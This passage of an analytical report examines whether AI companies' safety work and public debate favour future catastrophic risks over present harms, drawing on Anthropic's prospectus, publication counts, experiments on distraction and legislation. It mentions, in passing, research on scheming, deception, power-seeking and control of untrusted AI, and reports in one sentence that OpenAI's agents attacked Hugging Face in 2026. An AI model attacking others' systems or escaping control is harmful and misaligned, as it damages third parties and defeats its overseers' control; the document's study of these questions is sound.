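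A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its finances in a prospectus. Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's in September 2026. The draft described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear, but did not give its cost, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the draft described safety research as competing with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. Lawyers write such warnings to investors broadly, but this is still a developer's direct statement about its own trade-off, which is with model development rather than content review.

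The full prospectus, which Anthropic published on 26 October, contains much more about computing costs. Tom's Hardware used it in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* to estimate how the company divided those costs in the first half of 2026.

| Use of compute, January to June 2026 | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.64 billion |
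| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $8.95 billion |

None of the coverage of Anthropic's S-1 filing reports a figure for safety spending. Even *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long commentary by thezvi, doesn't give one, though thezvi is a blogger who follows AI safety closely and complains that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing is nearly 440 pages long, so the coverage could have missed a figure, but a total for safety would have been among the more newsworthy things in it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic treats compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers.

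If safety took 6% of the $5.93 billion, its compute cost about $360 million over the six months, or 4% of the company's total compute bill. This is a rough guess and could be badly off, because the sample week came after the six months had ended, the $5.93 billion includes internal use of Claude that may not be research, and the 6% has all the problems already described. It also leaves out salaries, which are the main expense for some kinds of safety work.

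Money doesn't seem to be what limits Anthropic's safety research at present. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi. Computing power was scarcer, with customer demand consistently exceeding supply, according to the prospectus. Dismissing content reviewers would do little to help alignment researchers at a company in that position. In the invented company, ending all 1,000 contracts would save $30 million a year, but that would help an alignment team short of chips only if someone had spare chips to sell. Moving chips from another research team or from customers would be much faster.

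Some costs of safety wouldn't appear as safety spending even if AI companies published that figure. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. With a delay like that, the company receives revenue late or never.

Enforcement can be expensive in the same way. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. That would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion it earned in the first nine months. Many of these customers were probably rival developers using Claude's answers to train their own models, so the estimate doesn't measure harm to the public. But it shows that a stricter safeguards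 team could cost a company far more in lost sales than in wages, and a headcount would leave out nearly all of that cost.

### The other developers

No equivalent compute share is known for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Business Today reports that Anthropic urged other developers to publish comparable measurements but admitted that the industry has no standard method for making them.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which is an estimate of actual use. OpenAI has filed for a share sale confidentially, so its documents for investors aren't yet available for comparison. Altman has said that the sale won't take place in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

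SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June. Risk factors filled about 38 of the 277 pages in SpaceX's listing document and about 80 of the 261 in Anthropic's draft, according to Hindustan Times. Long warnings protect a company from lawsuits by disappointed investors, so the page counts don't show how much either company spends on reducing those risks. The only staffing number for xAI is the reported team of two or three. Meta wasn't among the four companies in Olson's count, and Google DeepMind's share of that count is unknown.

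### Proposals for better figures

Headcounts will probably become less informative as AI does more of the research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that developers track the capital share of their research spending, roughly the part spent on things like computing equipment instead of people. They also propose recording how researchers divide their time and checking whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research.

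These measures would detect shifts in research effort that a staff count can't. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and had been running about 30,000 research and engineering agents a month earlier. An agent isn't equivalent to an employee, but if most of the agents work on capability, the balance between safety and capability research could shift substantially without any change in the number of people on each team.

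*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal. Each company would log all its computing work in a database, recording the chip hours, type of work, user and model, and then publish the totals. The proposal is meant to let outsiders verify a slowdown in AI development, so it mainly separates capability research from everything else. In the paper's illustration, a company that isn't slowing down puts 66% of its compute into capability research, while a company that is slowing down puts 20% into it and gives 51% to customers.

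The proposed log would also help show how safety compute is divided between present and future harms. It has a separate entry type for monitoring, and one sample entry records a safeguards team running a classifier that detects misuse. With such a log, an auditor could add up the compute for live safeguards and compare it with the compute for alignment research, which nobody outside the companies can do now. The auditor would still have to decide which misuse counts as present harm, since one classifier may check the same conversation for both fraud and help with nerve agents.

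Companies would have reasons to mislabel their work, and Dean and Larsen expect some to try. They think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even when a company is trying to cheat. That is accurate enough to tell 66% from 20%, but much less useful for checking a safety share that is itself around 6%. Outsiders would therefore need a more exact method to check a safety share than to check a general slowdown.

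The choice of base also affects what a published share can reveal. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that splits its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Extra safety compute can come from either of the other two. Taking it from capability research delays more powerful models, while taking it from customers leaves their arrival dates unchanged but gives users a worse service now. (Some reformers want guaranteed minimum shares for both safety research and customers.)

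Safety's share of R&D compute barely shows whether a company expanded safety research with compute taken from capability research or from serving customers. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 62 for capability research, 4 for safety research and 34 to serve customers. Safety has 6% of the R&D compute. If the company doubles safety research with 4 units from capability research, that share rises to 12%. If it takes the 4 units from customers instead, total R&D grows to 70 units and the share rises to 11%. Only the first choice slows the development of new models, yet the published percentages would be almost the same. To show which choice they had made, companies would have to report how they split all their compute.

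Gan's model does not include content moderators, which is a reasonable simplification for a study of computing power. The omission also shows how separate the debate over safety compute has become from the debate over trust and safety jobs.

### Which figures compare present and future harms

| Figure | What it compares | Value for the present–future question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olson's 3.4% | Safety staff with all staff | None, because the count doesn't separate kinds of safety work |
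| Epoch AI's job advertisements | Sales with research and other jobs | None directly; sales was the part gaining share |
| Anthropic's 6% and 12% | Safety with capability in R&D compute | Slight, since live safeguards are probably mostly outside the base |
| Anthropic's prospectus | R&D compute with compute for customers | None, because both parts may contain safety work |
| Moderator counts under EU law | A platform's moderators with its own past numbers | Covers present harms only, and mostly at companies without much alignment research |

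Figures from one company, taken a year apart with the same definitions, would be more useful than any of these. If the invented company went from 150 safeguards staff to 100 and from 60 alignment researchers to 110 on a flat safety budget, crowding out would be a serious possibility, though its managers would still have to explain whether they cut one team in order to expand the other. If both teams stayed the same size while the sales force doubled, safety's share of the company would fall without either team losing anything to the other.

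## Does published safety research favour future risks?

AI companies rarely disclose budgets, but their published papers can be counted. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that only about 4% of five companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk areas such as misinformation, medicine and persuasion, compared with 6% at six universities. Research on harm from products in use is therefore scarce at universities as well as companies. Papers about specific catastrophes are also scarce. Most published safety research is about training models to behave as intended, working out what happens inside them or finding ways to make them fail, and much of it could reduce present harms, reduce future risks or help sell products.

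### How Strauss and colleagues made their count

The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 whose title or abstract included terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic and incomplete coverage of OpenAI, so they also collected research from those two companies' websites. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI.

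To find the safety research, the study first kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word like "risk", "bias", "testing" or "alignment", which removed about half. It then used a language model to check whether each remaining paper was about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, and the model assigned each one to a single category, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, or ethics and bias.

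Many papers have authors at several institutions, so the researchers divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. The researchers left out the shares of authors at institutions outside the study, which reduced the sample to the equivalent of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

Finally, they searched all the generative AI papers, not only those on safety, for words linked to eight high-risk topics.

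| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Hallucinations, factual and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and other model behaviour | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
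| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Any of these | 67 | 217 | 43.9 | 60.6 |

(The rows add up to slightly more than the totals, presumably because some papers matched more than one list. The rates follow from the counts.)

Of the companies' 1,527 papers, 67 (4.4%) were on these topics, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6.1%). At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 93. The difference is about 26 papers, spread over five companies and five years.

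Medicine, misinformation and finance account for the gap. The universities published nearly seven papers on misinformation for each company paper, though they published only 2.3 times as many papers overall. The companies published on hallucinations and other errors at twice the universities' rate. The rates for the other four topics were fairly close.

### What the 4% does and doesn't cover

The 4% is a share of all generative AI research, most of which has nothing to do with safety. For example, a paper on using a language model to analyse company accounts would match the finance list, and only 18% of the papers that matched that list were safety research. Across all eight topics, roughly 115 of the matching papers were safety research. The sample contains 693 safety papers after the adjustment for authorship, so about one in six of them concerned a high-risk topic. That estimate combines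 companies and universities, because Strauss and colleagues don't give the safety shares separately for each.

The search also left out much of what trust and safety teams do. The lists contain no terms for harassment, hate speech, self-harm or child sexual abuse imagery. A paper on how to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide would count only if it used a listed word, such as "hospital" or "persuasion".

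Strauss and colleagues found no papers on chatbot addiction or on relationships with chatbots, even though families were already suing Character.AI over both. But "addictive" was the only search term that referred directly to either subject, so they could have missed a paper on loneliness or emotional dependence. The sample also ends in March 2025, before the parents in *Raine* sued OpenAI, so it excludes any research that companies have published in response.

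They found only four papers on moderation and filtering. Two were about reviewing advertisements for Google, one was about moderation in open-source software projects, and one was about showing moderators explanations of the bias implied in toxic posts. None seems to be about moderating conversations with a chatbot, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's enforcement staff do every day.

The company figure mostly reflects Google and DeepMind, which account for 969 of the 1,527 company papers, or 63%. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 126 between them. At the average rate, those two would have published five or six papers on the high-risk topics in the whole period, so the 4% provides very little evidence about the two companies that critics of long-term safety research mention most.

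### Commercial incentives

Strauss and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that companies have commercial reasons not to study or publicise harm from their own products. The second is what they call "x-risk" ideology, whose adherents worry about human extinction, see the model itself as the source of danger, and pay less attention to the product and business around it.

The commercial part of the explanation fits the paper counts well. Research on hallucinations helps sales because a chatbot that invents facts is a worse product, while research on how the same chatbot spreads misinformation mostly helps the company's critics and anyone who wants to sue it.

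There is also some direct evidence that companies hold back unflattering findings. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its reviews of research before publication, according to t3n's *Weniger Transparenz bei Deepmind*. elbalad.news' *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, relaying Ars Technica, adds that the company delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. DeepMind also reportedly blocked two papers, one showing that its Gemini model was less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4 and the other on security flaws in ChatGPT. However, a person close to DeepMind said the company does publish security research once the affected firm has had time to fix the problem.

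But universities have no chatbot to protect, and they still devoted only 6% of their papers to these topics. Strauss and colleagues argue that academics lack the data. Companies hold the conversation logs and incident reports, and outsiders mostly have old or heavily aggregated chat data. If so, companies are partly responsible for the universities' low figure too. Convenience probably also matters, since running a model on test questions takes days, while following its users takes months.

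### Concern about existential risk

The evidence for the ideological part is weaker. Strauss and colleagues show that company research concentrates on alignment and testing, which mostly happen before a model's release. But research done before release can address harms that would occur soon after it. Training a chatbot not to describe suicide methods, for example, could protect a teenager the day after the model is released. Strauss and colleagues' alignment category includes both making a model helpful and harmless to its users and preventing it from deceiving people or seeking power.

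The number of alignment papers grew in the years when companies began selling chatbots. A company might have wanted such papers because it feared future AI or because its customers wanted a chatbot that followed instructions, and either motive would lead to the same growth.

One way to separate the two motives is to look for research that matters a great deal if AI might escape human control but does little for a product. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) provide a suitable but dated count in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI without large-scale accidents or misuse. They deliberately left out research on systems already in use, so their count can't show whether companies neglected that research.

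| Research area | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (translating a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 |
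| Model organisms (building small misaligned models to study them) | 1 |
| Safe interaction between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling AI systems that their developers can't trust | 0 |

The largest category is also the most useful commercially. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on human ratings) as a safety technique, but it also turns a program that continues a text into one that answers questions. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on versions that bring benefits quickly and to do less on speculative ones such as debate.

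Power-seeking, model organisms and untrusted AI are the areas most closely related to fears of losing control of AI. Together they had four papers, or 5%, which is fewer than one would expect if fear of extinction had determined the research agenda. Delaney and colleagues explain why companies might avoid research on power-seeking in particular. A system that runs a supply chain has to plan far ahead and pursue goals persistently. Researchers who study power-seeking worry about these same tendencies, but suppressing them could make the product less valuable.

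Interpretability research is the best evidence for Strauss and colleagues' view. It benefits products only indirectly, and most of the papers came from one company, Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain this better than ordinary corporate incentives. Concern about future AI probably influenced what Anthropic published, but it isn't needed to explain why companies worked so hard on human feedback.

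(The two studies aren't fully independent, because Strauss and colleagues took some of their Anthropic and OpenAI papers from Delaney and colleagues' collection.)

### Newer counts of conference papers

Later studies cover far more authors, though they don't separate companies from universities. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Papers on AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, and 2025 was the first year in which safety papers outnumbered them.

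Safety research grew much faster, but it doesn't seem to have replaced ethics research, which nearly quadrupled and roughly kept its share of all papers. Ethics research might still have grown faster without the competition, and its share of papers at the general machine learning and language conferences fell to 4.2% in 2025.

Silva, a critic of the safety field, expected its research to rarely address people whom AI harms now. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Only 0.8% of safety papers and 4.8% of ethics papers used evidence from deployed systems. But Silva was surprised by how few safety papers covered catastrophic dangers. Control of untrusted AI, scheming and deception, dangerous abilities and biological risk accounted for 28 papers in total, or 1.3%. Interpretability, attacks on models (red-teaming) and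 alignment training made up 72%.

The definitions affect these results in both directions. Silva assigned most research on social bias in language models to ethics, which lowered the share of safety papers that mention harm to people. Papers showing that toxicity filters or alignment training disadvantage speakers of African American English, for example, count as ethics even though a safety technique caused the harm. Silva also gave each paper only one main topic, so a paper about an attack that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen would probably count as red-teaming rather than biological risk. The true number of papers relevant to catastrophe must be higher than 28, though it would have to be many times higher to dominate the field.

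Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition of safety and found 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers at twelve conferences. In Silva's six-year total, ethics papers outnumber safety papers nearly two to one, so a critic and a defender of the safety field could each cite a study that supports their case.

Roytburg and Miller also found that 83% of collaborations on papers stay within safety or within ethics, which they describe as a schism. However, about half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so researchers are less divided than the collaboration figure suggests.

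*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) provides the strongest support for the idea that safety research favours future risks. It compares 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers. The ethics papers dealt largely with injustice and tangible harm, including unfair automated decisions that people cannot challenge. The safety papers mostly covered what could go wrong with capable models, such as AI agents that collude with each other or repeatedly improve themselves. The near-equal numbers result from how the researchers chose their sources and don't show the relative size of the fields.

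The failures that safety research anticipates aren't always remote. The safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed also covered jailbreaks, which are prompts that people already use to get around a model's restrictions. The study found that researchers in both fields are now concerned about jailbreaks, misleading benchmarks and models that nobody can explain.

### A count of what companies post

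In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) examined 59 posts on OpenAI's research blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index, up to 2025. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to each company's results over time. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling steeply at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

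Readers of Finke's cross-posted version pointed out that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carries many of its safety posts, so Anthropic's apparent decline may be partly or wholly an error. They also noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show that it neglects Gemini's safety. Finke accepted that the count needed a second version.

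One reader raised the more basic objection that companies keep most of their research on improving language models secret. Finke thought successful results would appear after about six months, but the reader replied that frontier developers rarely share such work at all.

Secrecy can greatly distort the shares. Suppose a company finishes 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects in a year, and publishes 15 of the safety projects and 5 of the capability projects. Safety is 20% of its research but 75% of its publications. If the company publishes 15 safety projects and 30 capability projects the next year to promote a new product, safety's share of publications drops to 33%, although the research hasn't changed. Finke acknowledged that something like this could explain Anthropic's decline, since the teams behind products such as Claude Code had become more vocal.

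Finke's categories also don't separate present harms from future risks. A post about protecting teenagers and a post about AI deception would both count as safety.

### Why papers can't stand in for budgets

Companies account for a smaller share of published AI research than they did around 2020. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the industry-funded share of AI papers grew from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020 and has since shrunk by about a seventh. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline at five AI conferences in the share of papers with an industry author, after a peak between 2018 and 2021. Strauss and colleagues noticed a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind between 2023 and 2024. A company may therefore have stopped publishing on a topic that its staff still work on.

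Trust and safety operations appear even less in published research, because removing a threat or banning a network of fake accounts doesn't require writing a paper. Some of the work is better kept private, since a detailed account of how a company catches fraudsters would help them avoid detection.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) relied on public documents to score AI companies. It credited Anthropic with advancing safety research because the company had described its research directions, but found no relevant evidence that Anthropic was empowering its trust and safety team. This lack of published evidence doesn't show that Anthropic's safeguards staff had little support.

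The hypothetical company used earlier to compare headcounts had 60 alignment researchers, 150 safeguards staff and 1,000 contracted reviewers. If the researchers publish 30 papers a year, the safeguards staff publish 2 and the reviewers none, alignment accounts for 94% of the company's safety papers but 40% of its safety pay. If the company then dismisses half the reviewers, its publication record stays the same, so publication counts can't be used to detect the kind of cut that X and TikTok made.

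They are more useful for comparing alignment researchers with responsible AI researchers, because both groups publish. Strauss and colleagues found that only academics were still paying attention to research on ethics and bias, which would fit Microsoft's and Meta's decisions to break up teams that worked on such problems. But they also noticed that companies increasingly treat bias as a trait of the model to correct before release, rather than a pattern to measure in use. Some of the missing bias research may therefore be among the alignment papers.

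## Does concern about future risks draw attention or money away from present harms?

Since 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and other researchers have argued that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI already does. Experiments with 10,800 people found no consistent evidence of this effect on public opinion. Grant records and recent laws also show little diversion, although a British government institute dropped bias from its remit in 2025 while keeping its work on catastrophic misuse. The argument is hardest to dismiss for companies with fixed safety budgets, but outsiders also know least about what happens inside them.

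### The critics' case

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published the open letter that Musk signed. It asked AI developers to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for six months or longer. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of large language models by Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

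All four objected in a joint reply published by DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including worker exploitation, the taking of data without payment, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products produce. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

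In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender gave a longer list of present harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. They argued that corporate research on extinction misdirects regulators, and they called the voluntary commitments AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 "toothless".

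Critics also say that companies benefit from talk of future risks. A writer for The Wire Science argued that warning about a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice from AI developers than fixing the harms they already cause. Most developers would lose money immediately if they had to pay artists for training data, but a ban on superintelligence costs nothing today to a company that can't build it.

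Some critics make a more modest claim. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that other AI risks are as important as extinction and much more urgent, partly because people will misuse AI long before it could go rogue by itself. This argument about priorities could be right even if nobody has diverted any money or attention.

The layoffs of ethicists made the complaint more persuasive. On 29 March 2023, Bove reported on the pause letter together with a *Financial Times* roundup of cuts to responsible AI teams at Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Readers learned that companies had dismissed people who worked on the risks of present AI just as well-known technologists were asking for caution about future AI.

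But many of those layoffs had happened weeks or months earlier, and the letter criticised AI developers for an "out-of-control race". It also asked them to refocus their research on making today's systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, which is similar to the work the dismissed ethicists had been doing. Musk was the clear exception, since he had both signed the letter and closed an ethics team.

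### Ethics and Alignment

Bristow and colleagues describe the two sides as Ethics and Alignment, and stress that these are stereotypes. Ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias and the social study of technology. Alignment came from older problems of controlling machines, and many of its members joined through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

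Ethics and Alignment researchers disagree about much more than money. Ethics researchers complain that the Alignment camp consists largely of affluent, highly educated white men, who are free to worry about extinction because algorithmic harms mostly fall on other people. They also accuse it of assigning probabilities to disasters without evidence. Alignment researchers reply that their critics dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument and often use insults instead. They also argue that working only on bias is pointless if catastrophe is likely.

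In a paper that DAIR presents on its website, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the drive to build AGI to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and they group the beliefs behind that drive under the acronym TESCREAL. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label explains anything. The dispute has little bearing on the question of diversion, because a link to eugenics wouldn't show that money for alignment came out of anyone else's budget.

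Much of the dispute is about how likely AI is to escape human control in the foreseeable future. Ethics researchers generally think the chance is negligible, and Alignment researchers disagree. If it is negligible, money spent on preventing it is wasted. People who hold that view may call the spending a distraction without meaning that it has reduced any particular budget for present harms.

Both communities also think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same regulations. The division between them became less clear in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and loss of control was no longer purely a future risk. After the attack, The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* called for aggressive regulation, although the left-wing magazine might once have sided with the sceptics.

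### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the critics' reasoning from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame debates around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
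2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect in the first premise, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
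| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More hype and investment | Yes; funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily |
| Executives dominate debates | Partly; academics and civil society take part too | Their existing wealth and power are likelier causes | It could |
| Companies frame debates around future risks | Limited evidence | Doubtful | To some extent |
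| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Mostly not | Doubtful | In principle |

They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported. They aren't disinterested, since one of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Some of their tests are also weak. For example, they cite Google's chief executive calling biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" as evidence that companies still discuss present harms, but a company would apologise for an embarrassing product even if it usually preferred to talk about future risks.

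The causes of the investment boom are also hard to separate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wants more work on AI safety, claims the opposite of Swoboda and colleagues. He writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the main consequence of the "doomer campaign" was to make AI companies far more powerful than they deserve to be. Nobody seems to have measured how many people invested in AI because of warnings about it, and ChatGPT's popularity would probably have attracted most of the money anyway.

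The second premise assumes that attention or money given to one set of risks has to come from the other. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* supports this by arguing that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. But attention to AI's future risks could equally come at the expense of tax policy or football, rather than AI's present harms. The article puts more emphasis on competition with climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

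Swoboda and colleagues argue that addressing future risks doesn't always take resources away from work on present harms. They say that concern about one AI risk can increase concern about others, and that many people who fear catastrophe also want action on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs may remain.

### What alarming headlines did to people's worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, that tested whether people who have just read about extinction worry less about bias, misinformation or job losses. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

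The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single subject, either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

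As intended, the headlines about existential risk increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
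| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(The P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment allows for the many comparisons the researchers made.)

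One result from the second experiment supports the critics. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the difference just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. The unadjusted P-value from that experiment implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 points is unlikely.

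There is also some evidence that concern spreads. The first experiment found a clear rise in how capable people thought AI was of causing immediate harm, but the third found a smaller rise that could easily have been chance. Together, the results suggest that five headlines about extinction have little effect on people's concern about present harms in either direction, though the paper's title is worded a little more confidently.

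A more basic limit of the method is that people can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, whereas newspaper editors and parliamentary committees have to choose how to use limited space and time. The first two experiments also asked people to rank risks, which does force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of distraction on the ratings. Five headlines also could not reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

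Even steady public concern about present harms wouldn't protect a moderation budget. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. But around that time, X had far fewer moderators than in late 2023.

Users' worry affects a company's spending only if it leads to something managers can't ignore, such as a fine, a lawsuit, a lost advertiser or a closed account. Most users never read a company's staffing figures, and leaving a social network means leaving the people on it. Even if the public stopped worrying about abuse, European law would still require platforms to deal with illegal content.

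### Legislators and government institutes

Legislation tests the claim about attention better than surveys do, because lawmakers' time is scarcer than survey respondents' concern. Swoboda and colleagues pointed to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. In autumn 2025, Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and another on companion chatbots, within about two weeks of each other. The 2025 laws fit their argument better than the veto did, because both kinds of law passed.

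Some members of Congress sponsor bills on both future risks and present harms. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal support a bill that would make developers submit information about their most advanced models to the Energy Department before release. They also support the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) considered it the most likely of the current bills to become law. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes two complementary laws, one for catastrophic risks and one for consumer harms.

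Passing a bill is harder than sponsoring one, though. The clearest federal success so far concerns a present harm. The Take It Down Act, signed in 2025, deals with intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* concedes that the panic of 2026 over rogue AI produced little legislation. If Congress passed so few laws on future risks, they can hardly have used up its capacity to legislate. They could still have taken up hearings and news coverage, which worries Representative Sara Jacobs. In *The AI Algorithm That Rejected You Answers to No One*, she calls existential fears fair but says that focusing only on them ignores discrimination in hiring, housing and lending.

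The most serious recent loss for rules on present harms came when Colorado removed a ban on algorithmic discrimination and a requirement for impact assessments from its AI law. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, blames this on more than 150 industry lobbyists, not on people worried about extinction.

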